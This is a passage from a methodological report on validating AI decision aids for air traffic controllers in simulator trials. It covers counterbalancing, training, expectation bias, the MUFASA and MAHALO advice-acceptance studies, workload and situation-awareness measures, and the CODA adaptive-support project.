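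The choice of scenarios also must not favour any condition. A simple solution is to give everyone the same scenario in the first run, another in the second, and so on, while the conditions rotate as in the table. Each condition is then tested equally often with each scenario, and any difference in difficulty becomes part of the period effect, which cancels out when the conditions are compared. However, the organisers can no longer tell whether controllers improved over the day or the later scenarios were easier.

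### The order of runs in Braunschweig

Hunger and colleagues print one agenda for the measured runs in their trial:

| Run | Day | Condition | First controller | Second controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | Baseline | Works | Works |
| 2 | 2 | Treatment | Works | Waits elsewhere |
| 3 | 2 | Treatment | Waits elsewhere | Works |
| 4 | 2 | Baseline | Works | Works |
| 5 | 3 | Treatment | Works | Waits elsewhere |
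| 6 | 3 | Treatment | Waits elsewhere | Works |
| 7 | 3 | Baseline | Works | Works |

On this agenda, each controller alternates between the conditions over five runs, starting and ending with the baseline. The average position of both conditions is the third run, so steady improvement would affect both averages equally. But people usually learn fastest at the start. Suppose the aid again has no effect and each run brings half the improvement of the one before, with response times of 20, 17, 15.5, 14.75 and 14.38 seconds. The three baseline runs then average 16.63 seconds and the two treatment runs 15.88, so the aid falsely appears to save 0.75 seconds. Two of the three baseline runs also come after a treatment run, so any habit of relying on the tools would make baseline performance worse still.

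Hunger and colleagues add that the order of the scenarios changed between pairs and that the single-controller runs always followed one another on the same day, but they do not list the orders. If only the traffic level changed from slot to slot, every controller still began with a baseline run. If the order of the conditions changed as well, the organisers had only four teams to work with: three pairs, and the seventh controller with an expert partner. Two teams could have started with each condition, which would put four controllers in one group and three in the other. The organisers could also have used four different orders, but with only one team per order, nobody could separate the effect of the order from the team's ability.

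For these reasons, varying the order probably only reduced sequence bias, and Hunger and colleagues go too far when they write that it precluded it. A list of infringements by run number would help show whether practice mattered. If most of the six infringements in heavy baseline traffic came in a pair's first measured run, lack of practice could explain them about as well as the lack of tools. Hunger and colleagues themselves want more practice runs in future.

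*The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* (Hunger and Materne, 2025) reports a follow-up trial with twelve controllers. The trial compared single controllers with teams at two traffic levels, which makes four conditions. Twelve controllers can be split evenly among four condition orders, but those who work the team runs together largely have to share an order. If the twelve stayed in fixed pairs, the six pairs could not be split evenly among the four orders, though eight pairs could have been.

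### The same controllers or separate groups

Organisers can avoid carry-over between conditions entirely by giving one group of controllers the aid and another the baseline. However, because controllers differ so much, this design needs many more of them than a crossover does. A crossover can in theory match the precision of separate groups with half as many participants, and often with fewer, according to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*. If response times have a standard deviation of 4 seconds between controllers and 2 seconds between runs by the same controller, a crossover with twelve controllers estimates the effect of the aid with a standard error of about 0.8 seconds. With two groups of six, the standard error is about 2.6 seconds, and matching the crossover would take 120 controllers.

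Few providers can release 120 controllers, so most trials of AI aids will have to use the same people in every condition. But *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs* recommends separate groups when the skill needed for one condition interferes with the skill needed for the other, as can happen with two keyboard layouts. An aid that changes how controllers scan the radar screen may cause the same interference. Teams can check for it in a rehearsal by having a few controllers work unaided before and after several hours with the aid.

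Greenwald (1976) points out in *Within-Subjects Designs* that participants in separate groups are also in a particular context, because they have experienced only one treatment. A controller who has seen only the new aid may rate it generously for lack of a comparison, or work with it differently from someone who used the old system an hour before. On the first day of service, every user will have come straight from the old system, so the crossover design is closer to reality in this respect.

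The aid's first serious failure can surprise a controller only once. After missing a conflict because the aid gave no warning, most controllers will be more alert in the next run, with or without the aid. Putting the matching unaided conflict earlier for everyone avoids this problem but gives up counterbalancing. Controllers will then have had more practice by the run with the failure, so if they still miss more conflicts in that run, practice cannot be the reason. Fatigue could still explain the difference, so the failure should come after a proper break and not at the end of a long day.

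### How much training is enough

O'Hara and colleagues want participants to train until their performance is close to its plateau, with no significant change between runs, and to pass a test before the measured runs begin. The pass mark should resemble the one for real plant staff. The practice must not include the scenarios used in the measured runs. Crews will still learn during those runs, so the order of scenarios matters even after good training.

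Training is especially important in nuclear validation because evaluators often compare performance with a fixed limit rather than a baseline. Counterbalancing can spread the effect of learning evenly across scenarios, but it doesn't remove it from the overall average. If operators need five minutes for an action in their first run and three by their sixth, whether they meet a four-minute limit depends on how much they practised beforehand.

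Harvey and colleagues admit that there is seldom time in air traffic trials to train people fully for a future way of working, and that organisers often cut training first when the schedule gets tight. Cutting measured runs would usually do less harm, because too little training biases the estimate in a way that more runs can't correct, while fewer runs only make it less certain.

O'Hara and colleagues also want the training to be very similar to what staff will receive in practice, so more training is not always better. If a provider plans a two-day course but controllers need five days to reach their plateau, a trial held after five days would measure experienced users and miss a possibly risky first week. The organisers could measure performance both after the planned course and at the plateau. A large gap would be a reason to lengthen the course or to introduce the aid in light traffic.

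Researchers need a rule set in advance and several practice runs of equal difficulty to show that performance has levelled off. For example, if average response times over four runs are 20, 17, 15.5 and 14.75 seconds, each gain is half the previous one. If this pattern continues, all future gains together will equal the latest, 0.75 seconds. That much further improvement is acceptable in a counterbalanced trial designed to detect a difference of 2 seconds, but too much in one designed to detect half a second.

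A non-significant change between the last two practice runs is weak evidence that controllers have stopped improving. Suppose six controllers improve by an average of 0.75 seconds, and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.75 ± 2.1 seconds, so the change is not significant, but the controllers could still be improving by almost 3 seconds per run. The organisers should instead require the whole interval to lie within a tolerable limit. If the group is too small for that, they can at least plot each controller's results, because the average may stay flat while some controllers are still improving and others are getting tired.

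Most practice runs contain no separation infringements, so the count can look flat from the first morning even while controllers are still learning. Response times, missed exit altitudes and the time a controller takes to deal with an advisory are more informative, but they may level off at different times. Controllers who have become fast with the aid may still be learning when to doubt it.

In the FAA study of planned en route tools, the few genuine losses of separation came early in the test runs, even though the controllers had trained for a week. Trial reports should therefore show the main results by run number as well as by condition.

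### When the aid learns too

Some aids adapt to the controller during use, for example by moving the kinds of route that the controller has accepted before to the top of the list. Counterbalancing does not work properly for these aids, because controllers who use the aid first are still getting used to the simulator when it collects their data, while those who use it second have had several hours of practice. The two groups therefore end up with different versions of the aid. If nobody resets it between participants, the eighth controller also gets a version shaped by the previous seven, and the participants' results are no longer independent.

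Resetting the aid before every run solves both problems, but shows only how the aid would perform on a controller's first day. To measure the effect of adaptation, researchers can give one group the adaptive aid and another a frozen copy, with the same training, scenarios and number of runs. In an invented example, the time to resolve a conflict falls from 50 seconds to 42 with the frozen copy and from 50 to 39 with the adaptive one. Of the 11-second reduction with the adaptive aid, 8 seconds come from the controllers' own learning and 3 from adaptation.

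The organisers also need to know when the aid is stable. They can save its state after every practice run and test each saved version on the same 200 recorded conflicts. If its top recommendation changes in 30 conflicts after the first run, 12 after the second and 4 after the third, it has nearly stopped changing, and the measured runs can begin once the controller's performance is stable too. Experts should review the changed recommendations, because an aid that copies a controller's preferences can also copy bad habits. The controller would then accept more of its advice without handling the traffic any better.

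## Controlling for the expectations of controllers and testers

Some controllers come to a trial expecting the aid to make their work safer, others expect to lose their jobs to it, and most can guess which result the organisers want. Practice and counterbalancing don't remove the effects of these expectations, because controllers still know in every run whether the aid is on.

### What controllers may want from a trial

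Participants may give the data they think the testers expect, which O'Hara and Wachtel describe as one form of participant response bias. They do this partly out of politeness. Harvey and colleagues warn that participants may be reluctant to criticise a system, especially if the experimenter seems to be promoting it. If the engineer who built an aid stands beside the screen and asks whether it was helpful, many controllers will say yes.

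Other motives can bias the results in the opposite direction. According to Harvey and colleagues, controllers want to know whether a new system threatens their career and whether they will still enjoy the job. They like solving conflicts and dislike data entry, so they may resist an aid that solves the conflicts and leaves them the data entry. In Braunschweig, every good run by a single controller was also evidence that the sector didn't need a second one. Nothing suggests that the participants held back, but a controller worried about staffing could rate the workload one point too high without anyone being able to prove it.

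People who helped design a tool may defend it, or resent that the team ignored their suggestions. Opinions also spread within a group, where few people want to contradict the majority. Participants who believe they are being asked to "sign off" on a system give more guarded answers, so Harvey and colleagues advise telling them how the organisers will use their feedback. This helps in an early trial, but a trial shortly before introduction is part of the approval, and the organisers should not tell participants otherwise.

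Controllers may also work more carefully because someone is watching, which researchers often call the Hawthorne effect. Much of this effect cancels out if observers watch both conditions equally, but not if visitors gather behind the controller only when the AI is on. Even with equal observation, a controller who is being watched may check every advisory, so the trial will underestimate complacency on an ordinary night shift. The organisers can keep observers out of sight and use the same cameras in every run.

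### How testers influence the outcome

Testers' hopes can also affect the data, a problem O'Hara and Wachtel call tester expectancy bias. A single word in the briefing can introduce it. In luggage-screening experiments by Madhavan and Wiegmann, the adviser was either a person or a machine, and either a novice or an expert. Westin, Borst and Hilburn review this work in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* and conclude that people initially expect more of the machine if both advisers are novices, and more of the human if both are experts. Calling the aid an "expert system" in the briefing therefore influences participants before the test begins.

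A tester who leans forward just before a seeded error alerts the controller to it. Pseudo-pilots who choose when to trigger an event can also influence the result, since one who hopes the aid will succeed may unknowingly wait for a quiet moment. Software can prevent this by triggering the event at a random time within the scripted window.

After a simulation, testers choose which incidents to replay in the debriefing and which events to count. The 800-foot rule for counting infringements in Braunschweig was reasonable, although it removed more cases from the treatment than from the baseline. But if testers choose such a rule after seeing the results, they can easily find good reasons for the version they prefer.

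### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

When a controller rejects an aid's advice, the advice may be poor or the controller may dislike taking advice from a machine. The European project MUFASA tried to tell these explanations apart by secretly replaying controllers' own solutions to them as the aid's advice. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives the fullest account.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part. Twelve worked en route traffic, three were en route trainees near the end of their training, and one worked in a tower. In the first week they resolved conflicts without advice in sixteen two-minute scenarios. These were four basic traffic situations, each in four versions with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed. All aircraft flew at the same altitude, so controllers could change only heading and speed. The simulation ran at four times real speed.

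The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advisories. In the fourth week the same controllers returned to work with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advisories repeated the controller's own solution to the same conflict, and the other half repeated a colleague's different but safe solution. Controllers had fifteen seconds to accept or reject each one. In the debriefing they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

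| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisories | 256 | 256 |
| Accepted | 192 (75.0%) | 145 (56.6%) |
| Rejected | 64 (25.0%) | 111 (43.4%) |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The difference in acceptance was significant (p = 0.005). Controllers also accepted more advice in heavy traffic than in light traffic (74.6% vs. 57.0%), perhaps because they had less time to examine it. The exact counts are less certain, because they work out to 32 advisories per controller while Westin describes only 16 runs with the aid, and because TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* gives 61 rejections of controllers' own solutions instead of 64.

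It is tempting to read the 25% as prejudice against machines, but the experiment cannot show this, because every advisory carried the same label. To measure the effect of the label, the researchers would have had to present the same solutions as human advice too. With invented acceptance rates, the full comparison might look like this:

| | Presented as automation | Presented as a controller's advice |
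| --- | --- | --- |
| Own earlier solution | 70% | 80% |
| Colleague's different solution | 50% | 60% |

Here the content of the advice changes the rejection rate by 20 percentage points, and the label changes it by 10. Controllers reject 20% of their own solutions even when they believe a person suggested them, so something other than dislike of machines must explain those rejections. Only the first column comes from MUFASA.

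The instructions may also have raised the rejection rate. The researchers told controllers that each advisory would resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Westin sees no reason why this should distort the comparison between controllers' own solutions and their colleagues', which seems right, but the instructions make the 25% hard to interpret on its own. The aided runs always came last, so some controllers may have found better solutions in the meantime.

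### The 2015 follow-up

Westin, Borst and Hilburn then tested three explanations with fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Controllers might have changed their minds about the best solution, distrusted automation, or misunderstood the advice because of how the screen presented it. As before, the researchers recorded each participant's solutions and later presented them as advice. This time the traffic ran at twice its real speed.

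| Explanation | Participants | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistency | All fourteen | The same disguised conflict, four times without advice | Ten solved it the same way every time by at least one of four definitions |
| Bias against automation | Five experienced controllers | Advice labelled "human" or "automation" | 19 of 20 advisories accepted |
| Unclear display | Nine trainees | Two ways of drawing the safe headings and speeds | 26 of 36 accepted, with no difference between displays |

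In the test of bias, the briefing before one set of runs stated: "All resolution advisories suggested in this session are made by an air traffic controller." For the other set, the sentence ended with "generated by automation" instead. A label in the advisory window repeated the source. Each controller received one advisory for each combination of label and content, which gives the total of twenty. The only advisory rejected was a controller's own solution labeled as automation.

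The controllers accepted almost all the advice, so this test could hardly have detected a bias. They knew that all of it was safe, and one said there was "no reason to distrust" it. Two of the five said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, perhaps out of politeness or because they saw no point in arguing with a safe solution.

The labels may have affected opinions more than behaviour. On average, the controllers rated the "human" solutions as safer and as closer to their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. However, most ratings were close to neutral, and two of the five controllers gave neutral answers throughout. Westin and colleagues could not establish a source bias from so few people.

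The trainees found one of the displays much easier to understand, but this did not change how often they accepted the advice. They accepted 77.8% of their own solutions and 66.7% of other people's. This difference was in the same direction as in MUFASA but was not significant.

Inconsistency is the most plausible of the three explanations, though how consistent controllers appear depends on how consistency is defined. Six of the fourteen always acted on the same aircraft first, but only three always turned that aircraft to the right. Westin later analysed the unaided solutions from all the experiments, including those from Shannon. Controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind the other, but not in the direction or size of the turn. An advisory has to specify these details, so a controller may well reject an old solution without prejudice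 against its source. A more direct test would be to check whether the controllers whose solutions varied most also rejected old solutions most.

A later project, MAHALO, had similar difficulties. Westin, Borst and colleagues describe its experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. In Italy and Sweden, 34 controllers each resolved 36 conflicts without advice. Several weeks later, they received advice modelled on their own solutions, on those of the group, or on a mathematical optimum. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario and least with it in one Swedish scenario. Most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, direction of turn or separation distance when the same conflict came up again, which made it hard to define a personal style. The experiment did not vary the stated source of the advice,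 so it cannot show whether controllers reject advice because it comes from a machine.

### What the organisers can hide

In a drug trial, neither patient nor doctor need know who gets the real pill. A controller who has trained with an aid and sees its advisories on the screen obviously knows that it is on. But the organisers can often hide other things:

| Hidden from the controller | Method | How the secret may get out |
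| --- | --- | --- |
| Which adviser is running | Same window, sounds and delay for learned and rule-based advice | One adviser has a recognisable style |
| Where an advisory came from | Human solutions presented in the aid's format | The controller recognises the traffic or the solution |
| The result the organisers expect | A neutral description of the study | The controller guesses it |
| When a seeded error will come | A general warning that the aid can be wrong | Earlier participants talk |

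O'Hara and Wachtel recommend double-blind procedures where possible, so that neither the controllers nor the testers know the condition. For a comparison of two advisers, a computer can choose the version for each run and store the choice under a code that nobody looks up until the scoring is complete. This method would suit the JARVIS trial conditions that differed only in how the software ranked solutions. At the end, the organisers can ask controllers which version they think they had in each run, and if most are right, the blinding has failed.

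Disguising the source requires secrecy, so the MUFASA researchers had to ask each participant not to tell colleagues about the replays. Controllers who feel tricked may not volunteer again, but the consent form can state that the organisers will withhold some details until the end. A disguised comparison can show whether the advice is better. The provider still needs an open trial to learn what controllers will do with the advice, because everyone will know from the first day of service that it comes from an AI.

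### Briefings, debriefings and scoring

O'Hara and Wachtel want detailed written procedures for briefing participants, for starting and stopping runs, and for any contact during them, and they want testers trained in why these rules matter. A neutral script might read: "The system will sometimes suggest a heading. The suggestion may be good or bad, and the decision is yours." The tester should not add that the aid halved the number of conflicts in earlier tests. Recording the script keeps tone and wording the same for everyone, but it cannot undo the influence of what controllers have already heard from managers or colleagues. Briefly asking controllers what they expect before the briefing at least puts their expectations on record.

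After the runs, each controller should answer the questionnaires alone and then be interviewed individually. A group discussion can follow, since one person's comment often helps others remember or explain an event, but opinions that change during it should not replace the earlier answers. This order offers less protection against participants influencing each other when they have spent three days working in pairs and eating lunch together. Managers should stay away from the interviews because controllers may say what they think their managers want to hear.

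Scorers can usually work without knowing the condition if they see only the aircraft tracks and the controller's instructions, with the advisory window removed from the recording. Clues may remain, for example if a controller mentions the aid aloud. A scorer who guessed the condition at random for 40 clips, half from each condition, would get about 20 right and have only about a 0.1% chance of getting 30 or more. A scorer who gets 30 right can evidently tell the conditions apart, and the organisers should remove more clues or rely more on automatic measures.

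A plan registered before the first measured run limits the choices testers can make later. It should name the main measure, the planned comparisons, the scoring rules and the reasons for excluding data. Harvey and colleagues would restrict statistical tests to comparisons planned in advance and report every result, including those that show no effect. If an aid changes nothing and the team tests twenty independent measures at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false "effect" is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Developers who do not want to publish their plans can deposit them with the regulator. Registration does not make a bad design fair, because a team can still register an easy baseline or a flattering briefing.

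### Who should run the trial

The developer knows the aid best but also gains most from a good result. O'Hara and Wachtel therefore want the validation team to be independent of the people responsible for the design. In the United States, the NRC reviews the team as well as the tests in a nuclear validation, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021).

Independent testers should write the final scenarios, brief the controllers, run the sessions and score them. The developer can still supply the frozen software, help with training and repair technical faults. If its engineers have to be in the building, they can sit in another room and log every intervention. The contract should let the testers publish an unfavourable result.

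Testers who are independent of the designers can still have conflicts of interest. A consultancy may hope for more work from the developer, and a provider that has already promised savings needs the aid to pass. Researchers can be attached to an idea as well as to a product. Westin, Borst and Hilburn proposed the theory that controllers prefer advice resembling their own solutions, and also ran the experiments that tested it. They published the weak results of the follow-up, which is reassuring, but a replication by another group would be more reassuring.

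Harvey and colleagues count union representatives as stakeholders and include them in the team that plans an exercise. A union can ask for a written guarantee that managers will not use individual results to discipline or select staff, which gives controllers one less reason to be guarded. It can also insist on questions that the developer would rather avoid, such as what happens when the aid fails on a night shift with minimum staffing. But unions have their own interests, particularly when a trial could lead to job cuts. Their representatives should help to set the questions and check the conditions, but should have no more part in scoring than the developer does.

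### Involving controllers without testing the same people

Controllers' advice can improve the design of a trial, so excluding them is a poor way to protect it from bias. Harvey and colleagues want their advice before the exercise begins, and Idaho National Laboratory values what expert users teach the designers of nuclear control rooms. Before the MUFASA experiment, a group of controllers found several faults in the prototype display. The researchers moved it from a separate window onto the radar screen and limited its predictions to eight minutes, since en route controllers tend to resolve conflicts at short notice. Without these changes, participants might have rejected advice because the display was awkward.

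The same experience makes these controllers unsuitable as test subjects. Besides knowing the aid too well, they may recognise scenarios they helped to write.

Small providers may run out of controllers who are new to the project. If a centre has 40 controllers, ten help with the design and each trial needs twelve new ones, only six remain after two trials. The provider can keep separate lists for design and testing from the start, and borrow controllers from other centres for later trials. If it has to invite someone back, it should report that person's results separately. Controllers who can no longer serve as test subjects can still rehearse scenarios, and Harvey and colleagues suggest that former participants may later help train their colleagues.

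## Measuring performance, workload and situation awareness

A simulator trial will almost never produce a collision, so the organisers have to measure more frequent events that can lead to one. They have to choose these measures before the first run.

### From a safety question to a few measures

O'Hara and Wachtel trace an operator's influence on safety through a causal chain. What operators perceive and think affects how they do their tasks, and their actions at the controls then affect the plant. Organisers can take measurements at all three levels, and other control rooms have the same levels:

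| Level | Air traffic | Power grid | Reactor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome for the system | Separation infringements, distance flown | Overloaded lines, customers without power | Margin on critical safety functions, breaches of operating limits |
| Task performance | Missed exit altitudes, time to resolve a conflict | Late or wrong switching instructions | Time to complete a required action, skipped steps |
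| Mental state | Workload, awareness of the traffic | Workload, awareness of weak points in the network | Workload, awareness of the plant's condition |

Critical safety functions are the things a nuclear plant must keep doing to prevent a release of radioactivity, such as cooling the core. The margin for cooling might be the number of degrees between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point. A similar early warning for grid operators is a state in which the failure of one more line would overload another.

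Suppose a provider wants to know whether a conflict adviser makes a sector safer. If the adviser works as intended, controllers notice conflicts sooner and instruct aircraft sooner, so fewer pairs of aircraft come too close together. Each of these three steps needs one or two measures. If the number of such pairs does not fall, the organisers can then see whether controllers overlooked the advice or saw it and acted too late.

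Outcomes alone can also hide a poor tool, because skilled controllers make up for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that twelve controllers have no infringements with either today's system or a new aid, but their average workload rises from 40 to 65 out of 100 with the aid because they check every advisory against the radar. On a busier day, they may have no capacity for this extra work. Runs with heavier traffic can reveal the problem, since performance should fall first with the system that leaves controllers less spare capacity. Workload can also be too low. O'Hara and Wachtel note that operators usually perform best at a moderate level, because having too little to do leads to boredom.

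They also say that a good measure should be reliable, objective, unobtrusive, acceptable to participants and sensitive enough to detect the differences that matter. Few measures have all five qualities, which is a good reason to use several.

### Infringements, handovers and distance flown

In a count of infringements, two aircraft 4.9 nautical miles apart for five seconds count the same as two aircraft 1 mile apart for a minute. Trial reports should therefore include both how long each infringement lasted and how close the aircraft came, since a shorter infringement can be a closer one. The only infringement in light traffic in Braunschweig lasted 21 seconds, less than the average in heavy traffic, but the aircraft came about twice as close, within 1.6 nautical miles of each other.

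Hunger and colleagues give the smallest horizontal and the smallest vertical distance for these cases, and point out that the two may not have occurred at the same time. Suppose two aircraft pass 1 mile apart with 900 feet between them vertically, and a little later are at the same altitude but 4.5 miles apart. The separate minima are 1 mile and 0 feet, which sounds like a near collision. It is better to calculate, at every moment,

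r = max(horizontal distance / 5, vertical distance / 1,000)

with distances in nautical miles and feet, and to report the lowest value of r. The aircraft infringe separation whenever r is below 1. In this example r is max(0.2, 0.9) = 0.9 at the first moment and max(0.9, 0) = 0.9 at the second. If those were the worst moments, the infringement was a marginal one.

Software can also count the conflicts it predicts, typically two to twenty minutes ahead, but Hunger and colleagues decided against this measure because the count depends on the scenario. The time left before the predicted infringement when a controller resolves a conflict is more informative. Hunger and colleagues could not reliably identify when controllers had started to resolve a conflict, but the moment they finish is easier to find. After each instruction, software can recalculate the flight paths and record when the predicted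 infringement disappears. If it disappears four minutes ahead with the aid and two minutes ahead without it, the controller has gained time for other problems. But an aid that turns aircraft too readily would also score well, so the organisers need to measure the extra distance flown.

Missed exit altitudes also vary in severity, which a total count doesn't show. In heavy traffic in Braunschweig, single controllers had slightly fewer misses than pairs overall, but more misses of over 1,000 feet (6.6 per run, compared with 6). In light traffic, single controllers had an average of 0.6 flights per run that left through the side of the sector when they should have descended into the airspace below, while pairs had none. Hunger and colleagues consider such cases particularly critical because the controller of the neighbouring sector may not know that the aircraft is coming. The numbers are too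 small to establish a difference between single controllers and pairs.

Flight distance was measured along the whole route to the destination, since a shortcut within one sector can make the rest of the flight longer. In heavy traffic, single controllers reduced the combined distance of all flights by an average of 21 nautical miles per run, or 0.04%. In light traffic, they added 2 nautical miles.

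The fuel estimates do not fit these distances. In heavy traffic, the saving was 4,010 kg, or about 190 kg per mile saved, while a typical short-haul jet burns roughly 6 kg per mile. In light traffic, fuel use apparently rose by 3,225 kg for 2 extra miles. Something other than distance must have differed between the totals, perhaps the set of flights or their speeds. Comparing fuel with distance can catch such problems before anyone quotes the savings.

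### Four ways to measure workload

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that controllers fill in after a run. It has six scales from 0 to 100, for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. The simplest overall score is the average. For example, ratings of 70, 10, 60, 60, 40 and 30 give 270 / 6 = 45. If an aid reduces time pressure by 20 points and adds 20 points of frustration, the score is still 45, so trial reports should also include the six separate ratings. Controllers also answer from memory, so a hectic last ten minutes can influence the rating for the whole hour.

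Controllers in Braunschweig rated their workload every three minutes on the five-point instantaneous self-assessment (ISA) scale. These ratings capture changes during a run, but controllers may not answer when they are busiest. A prompt every three minutes makes about 15 in the 47 minutes analysed, or 375 over 25 runs, even if only one controller per run received them. Hunger and colleagues analysed 308 responses and left out unanswered prompts. If controllers ignored prompts mainly at the busiest moments, the remaining ratings underestimate workload.

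The time a controller takes to answer the prompt can serve as another measure of workload. Answering is a secondary task, unrelated to controlling traffic, so controllers are likely to put it off when they are busy. But they may also answer late because they were looking elsewhere.

Physiological signals, such as brain activity, pulse, skin conductance and eye movements, provide a continuous record and do not depend on the controller's opinion. They are hard to interpret, however, because a faster pulse can come from traffic, coffee or annoyance with the headset. According to *From Raw Data to Practical Application*, which deals with electrical brain activity (EEG) in air traffic control, software companies often supply finished indices without revealing the whole calculation. If such an index falls when the decision aid is on, researchers cannot check what produced the change.

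Some measures can't be compared across conditions that differ too much. Although time on the radio is often a good indicator of workload, it was a poor way to compare single controllers with pairs in Braunschweig. The single controllers used the radio far less, but they sent most instructions by data link and still had to decide on each one and enter it.

### Finding out what the controller knows

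The psychologist Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels. A controller has to perceive the elements of the situation, understand what they mean and anticipate what will happen next. For example, the controller sees that flight 7 is climbing, realises that it will cross the path of flight 9, and expects them to be too close in four minutes. There are several ways to find out whether this has happened:

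| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze probe | The simulation stops, the screen goes blank and the controller answers questions from memory | Interrupts the work |
| Online probe | The controller answers questions while the traffic continues | Adds a task and directs attention |
| Questionnaire | The controller rates their own awareness after the run | People do not know what they missed |
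| Observer rating | An expert judges awareness from behaviour | Nobody can see what the controller is thinking |
| Performance indicator | Software counts missed exit altitudes or late handovers | Such errors have other causes too |

Hunger and colleagues used missed exit altitudes and a seven-item questionnaire as measures. They decided against both kinds of probe, which they considered intrusive and not very sensitive.

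The choice of probe matters more when controllers have an AI aid. If the aid circles every pair of aircraft in conflict, controllers have less reason to memorise those pairs. They may do badly on a freeze probe, which hides the circles, and very well on an online probe, where they can read the answer off the screen. Both results are valid, because the freeze probe indicates what controllers would still know if the aid suddenly failed, while the online probe indicates how quickly they can find information when it works. A trial that uses only one probe can unintentionally favour or penalise the aid.

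Physiological signals may eventually offer a less intrusive method. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025) used a set of computer-based tasks and found that an EEG index from the back of the head was related to situation awareness. Variation in the brain's blood oxygen predicted performance but did not correlate with awareness. EEG measures also distinguished people actively working from people monitoring automation, with 76% accuracy. That accuracy is promising for comparing groups but too low for judging one controller at one moment.

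### How questions change behaviour

O'Hara and Wachtel warn that a question can prompt operators to look for information they would otherwise have ignored. For example, if the aid fails to report that flights 7 and 9 are converging, an online probe about flight 7's altitude at that moment could lead the controller to look at flight 7 and notice flight 9 beside it.

Asking the same question in every condition does not remove the problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that controllers overlook this conflict in 10% of runs without the aid and 40% of runs with it, and that the question halves both rates. The difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15, so the aid looks safer than it is. The organisers can avoid this by keeping probes out of the run with the most important seeded error, or by asking only after the controller has had time to react.

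Even a workload prompt every three minutes may keep controllers alert during quiet spells when their attention would normally drift. Sensor headsets can be uncomfortable, and they remind controllers that researchers are monitoring them. A few rehearsal runs without prompts or sensors can show whether these side effects are large. The organisers should use the same instruments throughout the study, because the effect of a change partway through could be mistaken for an effect of the aid.

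### Conflicting workload results in Braunschweig

The three workload measures in the Braunschweig trial led to three different results:

| Measure | Heavy traffic compared with light | Single controllers with tools compared with pairs without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISA rating | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Time to answer the prompt | No significant difference (7.34 vs. 7.30 seconds) | Significantly shorter (6.58 vs. 8.32 seconds, p = 0.011) |
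| Questionnaires | Higher | Slightly higher |

Hunger and colleagues summarise the questionnaire results from a separate study of the same trial. They suggest that the shorter response times could mean a lower workload, with the tools and data link more than making up for the loss of the second controller. Alternatively, they suggest that controllers in the baseline may have responded more slowly because they were talking to a colleague and paying less attention to the screen.

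A rough calculation suggests that radio calls alone could account for the difference. In heavy traffic, radar controllers working in pairs made an average of 133 transmissions per run, lasting 608 seconds in total, or about 4.6 seconds each. If the pilots' replies were equally long, radio exchanges filled about 43% of the 47 minutes. A prompt that appeared during an exchange would wait an average of 4.6 seconds for it to end, which adds 0.43 × 4.6 ≈ 2 seconds to the average response time. The same calculation gives 1.2 seconds for light traffic. The actual difference between the conditions was 1.7 seconds. These estimates are high because some controllers surely answered while listening, but they also leave out conversation with the planner.

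Talking is also work, so the delay reflects part of the controller's workload, but it does not show how much mental effort the traffic required. Doubling the traffic raised the ratings but had no visible effect on response times. Hunger and colleagues suggest that workload was generally too low to slow the responses. If so, reduced workload probably does not explain the faster responses in the treatment. The statistical test also treated each controller's many responses as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

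The ratings and questionnaires are easier to reconcile. Controllers gave an average ISA rating of 2.39, between "relaxed" and "comfortable", and a five-point scale can easily miss a slight increase in workload. The questionnaire answers may reflect the strain of sole responsibility or of using unfamiliar tools after one day of practice. They may also reflect what controllers thought about losing a colleague.

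Workload most plausibly stayed about the same or rose slightly. Both measures that responded to heavier traffic fit this reading, and neither suggests a reduction. A similar or slightly higher workload is still a good result for one person doing the work of two. Hunger and colleagues want further research into the contradiction. A follow-up could record all conversation and compare response times only for prompts that appeared during silence. It could also include pairs with data link, who would have a colleague to talk to but few radio calls to make.

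### CODA and support that adapts to the controller

The European project CODA measured controllers' mental state to control its decision support as well as to evaluate it. When its software predicts that a controller will run into difficulty, it proposes handing some flights to an AI. At a higher level of autonomy, it hands them over automatically, and the controller can take them back. In the final trial, four controllers worked simulated traffic in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025 (Bonelli, 2025, *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*).

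CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) explains how the system inferred a controller's state and acted on it:

1. A headset with eight electrodes recorded brain activity, and a second device recorded pulse and skin conductance.
2. Software adjusted the signals for each controller. Every minute, it rated workload, stress and mental fatigue as low, medium or high, and vigilance as low or high.
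3. Two models used the traffic to predict the controller's next tasks and mental state.
4. A simple algorithm combined this information and proposed flights for the AI, between five and two minutes before they entered the sector.

The technology was incomplete. A live connection made the simulator unstable, so an observer entered the controller's actions on a tablet. Another controller at a second console played the part of the AI.

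According to CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out*, four controllers from Italy and Germany worked traffic designed to produce different mental states in a November 2024 exercise, and the team used the data to set the values in its prediction models. In the final trial, Bonelli found that the predictions of workload and fatigue were reasonably good, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little.

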